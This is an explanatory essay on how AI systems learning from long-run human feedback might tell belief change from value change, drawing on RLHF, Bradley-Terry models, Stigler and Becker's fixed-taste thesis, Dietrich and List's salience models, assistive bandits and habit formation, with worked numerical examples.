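# Telling value change apart from belief change in long-run human feedback

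## Beliefs, values and the feedback an AI system learns from

People who use an AI system, or help to train one, give it feedback by comparing two answers, rating one, correcting a mistake, picking from a menu or explaining what they wanted. The system learns from these signals what to do. When people give feedback for months or years, their later signals often disagree with their earlier ones. They may have learned something about the world, come to care about different things, or just been tired. Telling value change apart from belief change means working out which of these has happened, from the feedback and whatever else the system can observe. The problem is new in machine learning, but economists and philosophers have long argued about whether tastes really change.

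### Learning from comparisons

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) lists the main forms of feedback as demonstrations, ratings, critiques, comments in ordinary language, and comparisons. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind OpenAI's InstructGPT and many later chatbots, relies mostly on comparisons. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out that people often find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one. Their running example comes from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgements of chatbot answers. A user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that the user should check a recent source. The user prefers the second answer.

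From many such choices developers want to recover a score, or reward, for every possible answer. Nobody can observe the scores directly, so they infer them with the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If option A has score s(A) and option B has score s(B), the chance that a person chooses A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = s(A) − s(B).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. Equal scores give a chance of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. One way to derive the formula is to assume that each comparison adds a random disturbance to each score and that the person picks the option with the higher result. If the disturbances follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the result is the logistic function.

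Fitting the model means adjusting the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a chatbot, the scores come from a second neural network, the reward model, which developers usually build by replacing the last layer of a pretrained language model with one that outputs a single number. Reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot to give high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its behaviour before this training.

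The data can reveal only the differences between scores, because adding 100 to every score would change no predicted choice. The data also don't separately record the reasons behind a choice. The user who preferred the Ramaphosa answer presumably believed that Ramaphosa was president and wanted a correct answer. Someone who wanted a correct answer just as much, but thought that Zuma was still president, might well have chosen the other one. In both cases the reward model receives a single label, and its score combines the effects of the belief and the wish for accuracy.

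Standard practice also assumes one fixed scoring function. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) calls the single reward a "strong structural restriction" even if preferences never change, since different people may rank the same answers differently. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, object to the assumption that the function stays the same while the person changes. Their objection matters more now that people talk to the same assistant for months. Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026), in *HorizonBench*, describe a user who likes Socratic discussion, becomes a chief executive, and from then on wants direct frameworks without saying so. In their test, built from simulated histories like this one, all 25 models picked the outdated preference more often than they would have if their errors had been evenly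 spread. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, similarly argue that safety evaluation mostly examines interactions at one moment and should follow people's changing preferences over time.

Even if an assistant noticed the chief executive's switch, it would not know why she made it. She may value speed more than she used to. Or she may have concluded that Socratic discussion does not help with her decisions, and would go back to it if she thought it helped.

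### How beliefs and values make a preference

Expected utility theory is decision theory's standard account of how beliefs and values combine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) explains that the theory uses a utility function, which gives each consequence a number, and a probability function, which gives each way the world might be a number between 0 and 1. An option's expected utility is the average utility of its possible consequences, each weighted by its probability. Utilities represent what the person cares about for its own sake (values), and probabilities represent what the person thinks is likely (beliefs). A preference, the ranking of one option above another, results from both.

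Expected utility theory has well-known difficulties. For example, people cannot compare some goods on a single scale, and some of their attitudes to risk do not fit the theory. Most work on learning from feedback still builds on it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), which argues that the field should move away from the theory, gives the usual formula, in which people choose an option with a probability proportional to e^(βU), where U is the option's expected utility and β measures how reliably people pick the better option. With two options and β set to 1, this is the Bradley-Terry model with expected utilities as the scores.

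A preference can change because the person's probabilities changed or because their utilities did. Belief change is a change of preference that comes only from new information or new opinions about the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of a shopper who buys fluoride toothpaste because she believes that fluoride prevents cavities, and who may well stop buying it once she no longer believes this. Her desire for healthy teeth stays the same throughout. Value change is a change of preference that would still occur if the person's beliefs stayed the same. Someone who tires of one brand of mustard and comes to prefer another need not have discovered anything about either. "Value" here covers both a taste in mustard and a conviction about justice.

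### Beef and lentils

Suppose that a user plans dinners with an assistant, which keeps offering a choice between beef and lentils. The user likes beef and gives it a utility of 2 if it does no harm. If it harms health, the utility drops by w, which measures how much health matters to the user. Let p be the probability, in the user's opinion, that beef harms health. The expected utility of beef is then

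(1 − p) × 2 + p × (2 − w) = 2 − w × p.

Lentils carry no risk and score 1.

At first the user thinks harm is unlikely (p = 0.2) and is moderately concerned about health (w = 2). Beef scores 2 − 0.4 = 1.6, which is 0.6 more than lentils, so the logistic function gives a 65% chance of choosing beef. Some months later the assistant finds that the user chooses beef only 45% of the time, which implies that beef now scores 0.2 less than lentils. Its score has fallen to 0.8, so w × p has risen from 0.4 to 1.2.

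An alarming article about red meat may have raised the user's p to 0.6 while w stayed at 2. Or becoming a parent may have made the user want to stay healthy for longer, raising w to 6 while p stayed at 0.2. Both products are 1.2, so both explanations fit the new behaviour exactly, as does a mixture such as p = 0.4 and w = 3. Observing more dinners of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of the product, but not of p or w separately. This problem is general, because choices alone do not determine which beliefs and values produced them.

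A reward model with one fixed score per dish cannot represent a change in the user's choices, let alone distinguish a change in values from a change in beliefs. Trained on equal numbers of dinners from the two periods, it would give beef a lead of about 0.19 and predict that the user chooses beef 55% of the time, which is wrong for both periods.

Suppose the assistant now adds smoked fish to the menu. The user enjoys it as much as beef and has always believed it has a 0.3 chance of doing harm, so it scores 2 − 0.3 × w.

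| | p | w | Score of beef | Beef chosen over lentils | Fish chosen over lentils |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 0.2 | 2 | 1.6 | 65% | 60% |
| Later, after belief change | 0.6 | 2 | 0.8 | 45% | 60% |
| Later, after value change | 0.2 | 6 | 0.8 | 45% | 31% |

A new belief about beef doesn't change how a user sees fish, whereas a new concern for health affects how they judge every dish that carries a risk. An assistant that mistakes one change for the other will therefore make wrong predictions about new menus, even if it predicts choices from the old one well. This assumes that the user's beliefs about fish haven't changed, but an article that scares someone off beef may well make them worry about fish too. Their choices about fish would then not show whether their beliefs or their values had changed.

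### Why the difference matters

The distinction also affects what the assistant should do next. Suppose the article was wrong and the true risk is still 0.2. With accurate beliefs and the same values, the user would choose beef 65% of the time, as before. That rate reflects the user's informed preferences, and an assistant that treats the 45% as a new taste is acting on the article's mistake. It would do better to tell the user about the evidence on red meat. If the user has instead come to care more about health, there is no mistake to correct, and an assistant that responded with reassuring facts about beef would be treating a decision about how to live as an error.

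This rests on a view that goes back to David Hume. A belief is meant to fit the world and can fail to, whereas a basic desire has nothing comparable to get wrong, so preferences can be criticised rationally only if they are inconsistent or rest on false beliefs. Some philosophers disagree and hold that even basic preferences are open to criticism, for instance when they conflict with a person's own preferences about what to prefer, as with a smoker who wishes not to want cigarettes. So a new value may deserve respect, depending partly on what the value is, while the case for correcting a false belief is much clearer.

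Carroll and colleagues reach a similar position from the engineering side. They point out that current reward learning lumps preferences together with beliefs, moods, biases and passing urges. If someone wants an AI system to behave differently only because their beliefs about the world have changed, they think it strange to model this as a change in the reward function. They say much the same of a person who turns down breakfast after just eating one. But they doubt that anyone can separate all these factors cleanly, and they note that trying to do so involves value judgements. A designer who models beliefs still has to decide whether the system should follow the user's actual beliefs or correct ones.

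### Noise

A third explanation for the missing beef dinners is that neither p nor w has changed and the difference is noise, meaning variation in feedback that reflects neither beliefs nor values, such as the effects of fatigue, inattention or question order. The Bradley-Terry model includes some of this noise, so a user whose scores stay the same still departs from their usual dish at 35% of dinners. With few observations, noise can be mistaken for a change in beliefs or values. Suppose the assistant has records of twenty dinners from each period, with beef at thirteen of the earlier ones and nine of the later. A user who chooses beef at a steady 55% of dinners would show a gap of four or more, in either direction, about a quarter of the time. With a hundred dinners from each period, the same user would show a gap as large as 65 against 45 less than 1% of the time.

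More data does not remove every kind of noise. A user who stops paying attention has a lower β, which pulls the share of beef from 65% towards 50%, however many dinners are recorded. Inattention alone cannot take the share below 50%, but a user who picks at random will, by chance, choose beef at 45 or fewer of a hundred dinners nearly one time in five. A menu that starts to list lentils first might push the share down further.

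The amount of noise in practice depends on the question. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and included the same six pairs in every session. The 404 participants whose answers they analysed completed three to five sessions over at most two weeks. On average, participants departed from their own usual answer to a repeated pair between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often for pairs they found hard. Steady scores with some randomness would also produce that pattern, because the two patients in a hard pair have similar scores. The researchers want AI systems to follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from fatigue or inattention, but a changed answer looks the same in either case.

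Some shifts are hard to place under any of the three headings. People who train a game-playing agent by rating it as it learns may at first reward it for trying and later only for succeeding, so the same behaviour can earn a good rating early and a bad one later. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) proposes this, and cites as evidence that similar stretches of play received dissimilar ratings in two of the three games it examined, with a less obvious effect in the third. Random rating would produce much the same pattern. Even if standards did rise, the raters may have come to believe the agent was capable of more, without changing what they wanted from it.

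Wording also affects people's answers. They judge a medical treatment more favourably when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, although the numbers are equivalent. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, take this as a sign that people often form their preferences while answering, so asking the question already influences them.

### Four views

Four views recur in the literature. One, which many economists took from George Stigler and Gary Becker, is that people's basic values stay fixed and that apparent changes in taste come from changes in information, prices or income. Many philosophers and psychologists hold instead that values themselves change, with age, habit, other people's influence, or experiences that leave a person wanting a different life. A more sceptical view, which draws on a result by Armstrong and Mindermann, is that no one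 can tell from behaviour alone whether a person's beliefs or values have changed, however much behaviour a system records. Kanwal and Tran, among others, think that how the change came about, and in particular the AI system's part in it, matters more than whether it was a change in belief or value.

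## The view that values stay fixed and only information changes

If people's basic values stay fixed, a lasting change in their feedback must have another cause, most often that they have learned something. According to Dietrich and List (2011), this is the orthodox position, and standard models of rational choice allow no genuine preference change because they treat a rational person's fundamental preferences as fixed. *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (Stigler and Becker, 1977) is the best-known defence of this view, and proposes that tastes "neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people". The title means "there is no disputing about tastes". Stigler and Becker thought there was nothing to dispute because tastes, like the Rocky Mountains, will still be there next year and are the same for everyone, whereas people usually take the saying to mean that an argument has to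 stop once it comes down to taste.

Their complaint was about method. They thought an economist who explains new behaviour by a change of taste has stopped explaining, since a change of taste can account for anything. They wanted economists to keep looking for a change in prices, incomes or information. The claim that matters for long-run feedback is that tastes are stable over time, which someone could accept while still thinking that tastes differ from person to person.

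### Music, heroin and advertising

Stigler and Becker assume that people want most market goods for what they help produce, such as health, prestige or the enjoyment of music. Households produce these things by combining goods with time and skill. The utility function covers these final products, which Stigler and Becker call commodities. A commodity has no market price, but it has a "shadow price", the cost to the household of producing one more unit.

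The economist Alfred Marshall had remarked that the more good music people hear, the stronger their taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker explain the same pattern without any change of taste. Utility depends on music appreciation, M, and on everything else, Z, through a function U(M, Z) that stays the same for life. People produce appreciation from listening time and from "music capital", the training and experience that help them get something out of what they hear. Listening today adds to this capital, so an hour of listening yields more appreciation later on. The shadow price of a unit of appreciation is

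π = w / MP − A,

where w is the hourly wage the listener gives up, MP is the extra appreciation from one more hour, and A is the value of the future time that today's listening will save.

If the wage is $20 an hour and we ignore A, a novice who gets one unit of appreciation from an hour of listening pays $20 for it. After some years an hour yields four units, so each costs $5. The listener now consumes more music appreciation for the same reason that people buy more of anything that gets cheaper. Listening time may rise or fall. If the lower price raises consumption from one unit a week to three, listening time falls from an hour to 45 minutes, but if consumption rises to six units, it grows to an hour and a half. Music therefore looks addictive, in the sense that listening time grows with exposure, only if demand responds strongly to the price.

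With heroin the effect is reversed. The commodity is euphoria, and each use reduces the capital that produces it. Suppose a dose yields four units of euphoria at first and one unit later. Euphoria has become more expensive, so the user cuts back from four units to two, but those two now take two doses instead of one. Heroin use grows while euphoria falls, provided that demand for euphoria is not very sensitive to its price. Stigler and Becker predicted from this that taxes or the arrest of dealers should reduce harmful addictions only a little, while a similar rise in the cost of a beneficial addiction should reduce it a lot.

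Survey data loosely fit the story about music. *Demand*, a chapter on how people cultivate tastes, cites Italian findings that people who take part in musical activities listen to all kinds of music, while non-musicians listen mainly to popular music. Practice may have given the musicians more capital, but people with broad tastes may also be more likely to take up an instrument.

Advertising is the case closest to belief change. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith had argued that advertising creates new wants. Stigler and Becker reply that it changes what buyers believe, rightly or wrongly, about how much of a commodity a product will give them. Telling people that a berry contains vitamin C, which prevents scurvy, changes what they pick without changing what they want. Stigler and Becker explain fashion in a similar way, as a constant desire for social distinction that different clothes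 satisfy over time. *Accounting for Tastes* (Becker, 1996) extended the approach by adding personal capital, built from past experience, and social capital, built from other people's influence.

Music capital fits awkwardly into a division between beliefs and values. The experienced listener need not have corrected any mistake, because an hour of Mozart now gives them more than it used to. The listener changed, and their beliefs changed to match. An assistant that noticed the new preference for concerts would be wrong to look for new information that explains it, but on Stigler and Becker's account it would be equally wrong to conclude that the user now cares about different things.

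### Learning one's own tastes

People also learn what they like. *Preference Discovery* separates learning about objective circumstances from learning about one's own tastes, and suggests that learning about tastes may explain why unstable choices in laboratory experiments tend to settle down as participants get feedback. Duraj (2018), in *Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility*, gives the example of an undergraduate who spends her first years finding out which careers appeal to her. Even after she knows, grades and internships keep changing her view of which jobs she is likely to get. Either kind of learning may change which courses she chooses.

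Duraj calls the model of someone learning about a fixed but unknown taste "gradual learning". Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki (2019), in *Dynamic Random Utility*, study the same idea. Let u be the utility that an option really has for a person, which never changes and which the person does not know. The utility that guides their choice at time t is their best estimate of it:

u(t) = E[u | what the person knows at time t].

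The estimate moves whenever new evidence comes in, so choices change although u does not.

Take someone who has never been to a string quartet concert. Their prior estimate of how much they enjoy such concerts has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They go to one, and their enjoyment of the evening is 2. One evening is imperfect evidence, because it also depends on the performance and on their mood, so this signal has a variance of 1 as well. If both distributions are normal, Bayes' rule weights each number by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance:

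new mean = (1 × 0 + 1 × 2) / (1 + 1) = 1.

The new variance is 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5. Suppose the alternative is an evening at the cinema, which this person knows to be worth 0.5. They would have chosen the cinema before the concert and will choose the quartet after it. Anyone who saw only the two choices might conclude that the person's taste had changed.

The new choice may still be wrong. With a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.5, there is a 24% chance that quartets are really worth less than 0.5 to this person. Further concerts would settle the question, with each moving the estimate less than the one before. Two more evenings at 2, for example, would raise it to 1.33 and then to 1.5. The person also cannot predict which way the estimate will move, because if they expected to like quartets more next month, they should already have raised it. This limits how choices can change over time, and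 Frick and colleagues use such limits in statistical tests to distinguish gradual learning from tastes that evolve freely.

A recent experiment suggests that learning of this kind could account for much of what looks like noise. Lévy-Garboua, Owen and colleagues (2026) had people choose repeatedly between musical styles, either all familiar or all unfamiliar, and recorded how satisfied they were after each choice. They then fitted models in which listeners learn their tastes by listening and also tire of what they have just heard. Participants departed from their best prediction of what they would enjoy in 61.5% of choices among unfamiliar styles and 44.7% among familiar ones. The best-fitting model treats these departures as exploration, which declines as people learn. The higher rate for unfamiliar styles is to be expected if people are learning their tastes. But the models assume that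 underlying tastes are fixed, and it is doubtful that exploration alone explains departures in 44.7% of choices among styles people already knew.

### Helping someone who is still finding out

When people learn only about the things they try, an assistant that influences what they try also influences what they learn. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, gave an early mathematical treatment of this. A multi-armed bandit is a standard problem named after slot machines. A player faces several arms with unknown average payoffs and has to divide their pulls between trying new arms and using the best one found so far. In the assistive version, each round has three steps:

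1. The person asks for an arm, based on the payoffs they have had so far.
2. The robot sees the request and pulls that arm or a different one.
3. The person sees which arm the robot pulled and receives the payoff, which the robot never observes.

The payoff represents the person's enjoyment of, say, a new desk arrangement. The aim is to keep regret low, where regret is the total payoff lost compared with pulling the best arm every time.

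If the person already knows which arm is best and only occasionally asks for the wrong one, the robot can pull whichever arm the person has requested most often, and the expected regret stays finite however long the game lasts. The same rule can fail badly when the person is still learning. Suppose one arm is known to give a reward of 0.5, and a new arm averages 0.7 but gives 0 on its first pull. A person who always asks for the arm with the best record so far will go back to the known arm, the robot will come to treat this as a settled preference, and neither will try the better arm again. Chan and colleagues proved that such a pair can permanently fail to return to the better arm. They also proved that a robot can do better, as long as the person asks most often for the arm with the best record. This robot ensures that every arm is retried at longer and longer intervals, and otherwise follows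 the person's most frequent request.

A poor learner can be easier to help than a good one. Under a rule called win-stay-lose-shift, a person stays with an arm that has just paid and switches at random after one that has not. Someone who follows this rule alone never settles on the best arm. But when payoffs are either 0 or 1, the robot can infer the last payoff exactly from each request, so it can do as well as if it had observed the payoffs itself. In simulations with four arms and fifty rounds, a person following this rule with a trained robot's help had a regret of 3.5, compared with 3.2 for the best unaided strategy. Across the strategies tested, those whose early requests carried more information about the best arm had lower regret with assistance (a correlation of −0.82).

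Ignoring learning also made results worse in the simulations. One simulated person asked for the arm with the best record 90% of the time and for a random arm otherwise. A robot trained on the right model of this person raised the total payoff over the fifty rounds by 2.13, while a robot built on the assumption that the person already knew their own preferences and made only random mistakes lowered it by 3.95. The opposite mistake usually did less harm. When the simulated person did know the best arm, robots trained to help learners still improved the result for four of the five kinds of learner assumed in training. But using the wrong model of learning could also do harm. The person in the 90% example gained only from the robot trained for exactly that strategy.

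All of these people were simulated, and their true payoffs never changed. The results therefore show what a system should do if values are fixed, but not whether they are. In a sequel, *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (2021), the robot could observe what kind of reward each arm gave, so it had to learn only how much the person valued each kind. This is closer to separating facts from values.

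Whoever controls what people try can also keep them from learning what they like. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried it?* (Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin, 2026) models consumers who discover their tastes through experiences that a firm or platform selects. A platform that knows where consumers misjudge their own tastes can choose experiences that stop them from finding out. A platform without that knowledge can still slow learning with bundles built around popular items, or speed it up with bundles that break up the usual combinations. So an AI system could do harm by influencing feedback even if nobody's values ever changed.

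### Whether any behaviour could refute the view

Stigler and Becker accept that nobody can prove their thesis directly, and it is hard to see how anyone could disprove it either. A defender of fixed values can say that the user who went off beef after becoming a parent never wanted health for its own sake, but always wanted time with the people they love, and that having a child meant each healthy year would bring more of it. A defender can explain any other apparent change of values the same way, by finding a more basic desire that stayed constant and a change in what serves it. A critic writing in Mises Daily complains that Stigler and Becker "define changes in taste out of existence".

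One commenter in an online discussion of AI and value change openly makes a similar argument, that what people call value change is change in instrumental values, the things they want as a means to something else. The commenter defines final values as those a person would not want to lose or see altered. Views about how to organise society ought to change as people learn, so they cannot be final values. This is partly a matter of definition, and the commenter grants that real people are not coherent enough to have unchangeable final values, that their values drift, and that they confuse final values with instrumental ones. The argument may describe what an ideally consistent person would protect, but it is not a reason for a system that learns from real people to assume that their values are constant.

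In *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, the philosopher Richard Bradley (2009) asks how much the thesis can explain and compares three models. In the narrowest, preferences change only because the person receives new information. A wider model also lets their prior beliefs change, and therefore how they interpret information, while fundamental desires stay fixed. The widest, which Bradley calls generalized conditioning, allows fundamental desires to change as well. Bradley objects that anyone who insists on fixed tastes will have to make assumptions about people's beliefs that may be just as ad hoc as the taste changes they were meant to replace, and no better supported by evidence. For example, if the assistant has no record of an article about red meat, a defender of fixed tastes can always suppose that the user heard something from a friend, but this is no more informative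 than supposing that the user's priorities shifted. The problem also affects consumption capital, since the components of household production functions are very difficult to determine, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

The best reply is that the thesis works as a research policy. Stigler and Becker call it trivial in one sense, because it only tells economists to apply standard economic logic as widely as they can, and they ask readers to judge it by its results. Prices and incomes are subject to known laws, such as that people buy less of a good when its price rises, whereas tastes can change in any direction. Someone who assumes that a user has a new taste has no reason to look for new information. Looking for it first will sometimes turn it up, and it is then possible to check whether the user saw the article and whether correcting it brings the beef dinners back.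 The more permissive models also have faults. In *Preference change and conservatism*, Grüne-Yanoff objects that Bradley's model is unrealistic and neglects an important mechanism of change.

The reply is convincing as advice about where to look first, but it doesn't show that there is nothing else to find, and researchers who follow it for long enough may stop checking. Hargreaves Heap (2024), in *What to Do about Preference Change?*, still calls preference change a "blind spot" for economics. Finding that a person received new information also doesn't show that the change was learning. A letter with news of a death may leave a sociable person with no wish for company, although nothing in it is a reason to think parties are less enjoyable than before. The letter would then have changed the person's values, as an illness might.

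More specific versions of the view can be tested. Evidence that harmful addictions respond strongly to price would count against the heroin account, and assuming that people learn gradually rules out some patterns of choice. A designer can therefore test whether a fixed taste combined with a stated learning process fits a user's record, but not the general claim that some fixed taste explains it.

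### Serving informed preferences

If a person's values are fixed, a system can aim for their informed preferences, the ones they would have with accurate beliefs. This target is stable, so changed feedback is new evidence about it. In the concert example, a system that averaged the person's estimates before and after the concert would value quartets at 0.5, the same as the cinema. The person's own best estimate is 1, which already accounts for the earlier uncertainty. Later feedback should therefore usually count for more. The misleading article about red meat is an exception because the later choices rest on worse information. A system therefore has to judge how well informed each piece of feedback was, using its date only as a rough guide.

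Besides correcting false beliefs, an assistant with this target would sometimes suggest things the user has never asked for, as the better robot does in the bandit problem. It might offer the chief executive who gave up Socratic discussion another session every few months, in case she had dropped the habit after one or two bad ones.

Stigler and Becker note that a heroin user who correctly foresees the consequences is better off, measured by the user's own utility, than if someone prevented them from using. A treatment that made the drug less damaging would leave the user better off still, so an assistant that aims to serve informed preferences should look for one. But if the user still wanted heroin after learning all the facts, that aim alone would give the assistant no reason to refuse to help.

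A deeper objection is that informed preferences may not exist in the form the system needs. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* criticises behavioural economists who try to remove the errors from people's choices and satisfy the preferences that remain. Their approach assumes that each person contains a rational agent with stable preferences that psychological mistakes distort. The paper finds this assumption psychologically and philosophically problematic. If people work out what they want partly in response to how a choice is presented, removing the errors may not leave one definite ranking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who have similar doubts, argue that because preferences change and depend on context, a general-purpose assistant should aim to meet the standards of a good assistant rather than treat the user's preferences as its target.

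An assistant that was certain of fixed values would also have trouble accepting a considered change of mind. Suppose the user who has stopped choosing beef reads the evidence on red meat, agrees that the risk is only 0.2, and still chooses lentils. An assistant that allowed for value change would then have good reason to think that the user now cares more about health, or about something else that counts against beef. An assistant that ruled it out would have to keep looking for a false belief, and might keep correcting a user whose beliefs were already accurate.

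## The view that values themselves change

The user who accepts the evidence on red meat and still chooses lentils has no false belief left to correct. Many philosophers and psychologists think such changes in values are common.

Dietrich and List (2011), in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, describe several possible cases of value change. A businessman survives a plane crash and devotes his life to charity. A workaholic falls ill and afterwards has different priorities. Someone with racist preferences befriends a new neighbour of another background and gives up the racism. Dietrich and List find it unsatisfactory to explain all these changes as the result of new information.

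Some of these examples are stronger than others. The businessman may have learned how suddenly a life can end, and the racist surely learned something about the neighbour, so a defender of fixed values could argue that only their beliefs changed. Changes that come from physical development are harder to explain this way. A nine-year-old who finds kissing disgusting is right about what kissing would be like at nine, so a change of attitude by sixteen doesn't correct a factual mistake.

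More generally, two people can know the same facts and care about different things, and it is hard to see why the same could not be true of one person at two different times. Stigler and Becker avoid this argument by assuming that everyone has the same tastes. Anyone who accepts that tastes differ between people needs another reason to assume that they stay constant within a life. But the argument shows only that values can change, not how much of the change in a person's feedback is due to value change.

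### When different properties start to matter

Stigler and Becker complained that a change of taste can explain anything. Dietrich and List's answer is a model that limits how preferences can change. They describe each option by its properties and assume that only some of these, the "motivationally salient" ones, affect a person's preferences at a given time. Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from*, illustrate this with four cakes. The person in the example has a fixed ranking of combinations of properties, which they call a weighing relation:

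sweet and healthy > healthy only > sweet only > neither.

To compare two cakes, the person considers only the salient properties that each one has and applies this ranking. The result depends on which properties are salient (an equals sign marks a tie):

| Cake | Sweet | Healthy | Rank if both matter | Rank if only sweetness matters | Rank if only health matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | 1 | 1= | 1= |
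| B | no | yes | 2 | 3= | 1= |
| C | yes | no | 3 | 1= | 3= |
| D | no | no | 4 | 3= | 3= |

If neither property matters to someone, all four cakes tie. If only sweetness matters, they prefer C to B. Once health matters as well, they prefer B to C, though they may have known all along which cakes were healthy.

There are 75 ways to rank four cakes, counting ties, but this person can have only four of these rankings. Whatever becomes salient, they will never prefer D to A. An observer who does not know the weighing relation can rule out fewer rankings, and Dietrich and List accept that a full test needs assumptions about which properties can be salient together, which situations make them salient and how the person weighs them. But even one such assumption limits the person's possible preferences. If at most three properties can matter at once, the person can sort options into at most eight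 groups, since an option either has or lacks each property.

The weighing relation follows from two main assumptions. The first is that people are indifferent between options with the same salient properties. The second is that when another property becomes salient, people's preferences between options that lack it stay the same.

The 2011 model replaces yes-or-no properties with dimensions on which options can score high or low. Under similar assumptions, and with at least three dimensions that can make a difference, the utility of an option x is

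u(x) = the sum of v_j(x_j) over all salient dimensions j,

where x_j is the option's position on dimension j and v_j gives the value the person attaches to that position. The functions v_j stay the same, and preferences change because dimensions enter or leave the sum. Suppose that an SUV scores 8 for convenience and 2 for energy efficiency, and a small car scores 5 and 7. If only convenience matters, the SUV wins by 8 to 5. Once efficiency matters too, the small car wins by 12 to 10. Dietrich and List think that many real buyers went through something like this when climate change became a political issue, since everyone already knew that SUVs used a lot of petrol. But buyers may also have been learning what burning petrol does to the climate, so this example is less clear than they suggest.

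The same model can include beliefs by using expected utility. New information changes the probabilities, while a change of salience changes the utilities. In the dinner example, new information would change p and a change of salience would change w. However, the basic model can only switch a concern for health on or off, so it can't represent a rise in w from 2 to 6. That would require degrees of salience, which Dietrich and List leave to later work.

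They also consider whether a defender of fixed values could redescribe every change of salience as learning. They object that people would then need beliefs and preferences about an enormous number of finely distinguished outcomes, including some they had never thought of. In another of their examples, a man fighting an alcohol addiction stays out of a bar because he predicts that the wine will tempt him once he is inside. Learners cannot predict which way their estimates will move, so he is not expecting to discover that wine is better than he thought. A defender could still reply that the man's tastes are constant, and that he avoids the bar because sitting there without a drink is unpleasant.

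They also argue, less convincingly, that learning could not easily explain people who switch back and forth, because Bayesian learners only ever rule possibilities out. But evidence can raise a probability one week and lower it the next without ruling anything out. Switching that reliably follows a person's surroundings would be better evidence against learning.

The plane crash and the smell of wine both change what is salient, but the effect of the crash may last for life and that of the smell for an evening. A system that learns from feedback should follow the first and probably treat the second as noise, but nothing in the model separates them. Dietrich and List also allow a reading on which the weighing relation is a stable preference over options as the person perceives them. On that reading, something deeper stays constant even in this model. They leave the choice between the two readings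 to psychology.

In *Dietrich and List on reasons*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects, more basically, that Dietrich and List give no informative account of what makes a property count. Suppose someone prefers coffee to peppermint tea because of the taste, and the coffee happens to come in red cups and the tea in blue ones. A model in which only the colour of the cup matters predicts the same choice. Dietrich and List could reply that the properties that count are the person's reasons, but an assistant would then have to know those reasons before it could use the model.

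### Habits

Economists have their own models of changing preferences. In models of habit formation, how much people get out of something depends on what they are used to. Let c be this month's consumption and h a stock built up by past consumption. A simple version is

utility = √(c − 0.5h)

next month's h = 0.8h + 0.2c.

Someone who has always taken four taxis a month has a stock of 4 and gets a utility of √2, or 1.41. They start a better-paid job and take eight. In the first month their utility jumps to √6, or 2.45. The stock then rises to 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 8 = 4.8, so the same eight taxis bring √5.6, or 2.37, in the second month. If they keep taking eight, the stock approaches 8 and their utility falls towards 2. By then, going back to four taxis would cut their utility to almost zero.

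Their choices change as well. Suppose a friend offers a theatre ticket worth 1.5 in exchange for four of the month's eight rides. In the first month, they would lose 1.04 by giving up the rides, so they accept. After eight months of eight rides each, they would lose just over 1.5, so they refuse, even though they have learned nothing new about taxis or the theatre.

Stigler and Becker could include h in an unchanging utility function and treat it like music capital. Both descriptions predict the same choices, so the disagreement is partly about what to call a value. Under either description, taking fewer taxis for a few months might bring back this person's old preference, but telling them more about taxis will not.

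People whose habits have settled do not always behave as though they had a single long-run utility function that an assistant could serve. Pollak's *Habit formation and long-run utility functions* gave a counterexample to an earlier conjecture about when such a function exists, and showed that in a linear model it exists only under a particular condition. Habits also don't always show up in data. Dynan's *Habit Formation in Consumer Preferences* (2000) looked for them in American households' spending on food and found no evidence of them at the annual frequency. This doesn't exclude habits that form and settle within months, or habits for particular foods that leave total food spending unchanged.

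### Markets, jobs and other people

Economists call preferences endogenous when the process that serves them also shapes them. Bowles (1998), in *Endogenous Preferences*, surveyed the evidence that markets, workplaces and schools shape preferences. In his view, an institution changes preferences only if its effect on people's behaviour carries over to situations outside it.

Some well-known findings do not meet this condition. In experiments by Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues, one player proposed how to share ten dollars with another. Proposers offered less when they had earned their role in a quiz and the instructions described the game as an exchange. Bowles concludes that market-like settings bring out selfish responses that people already have, and does not infer that the players had become more selfish.

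Studies of work come closer to showing that values themselves change. Robert Karasek followed Swedish workers from 1968 to 1974, when employers were experimenting with job design. Workers whose jobs became more passive also became more passive in their leisure and in politics, while those whose jobs became more active became more active in both. The pattern held in eight of the nine groups he examined. In an earlier experiment, Paul Breer and Edwin Locke gave people less than four hours of set tasks and found changes in their views on apparently unrelated matters, including the relation of the individual to society.

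Rewards can have lasting effects too. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people who do something for a reward come to like doing it less. In a field experiment with 1,261 prospective blood donors in Kansas City and Denver, William Upton found that people with a strong record of giving blood were substantially less likely to donate when offered money.

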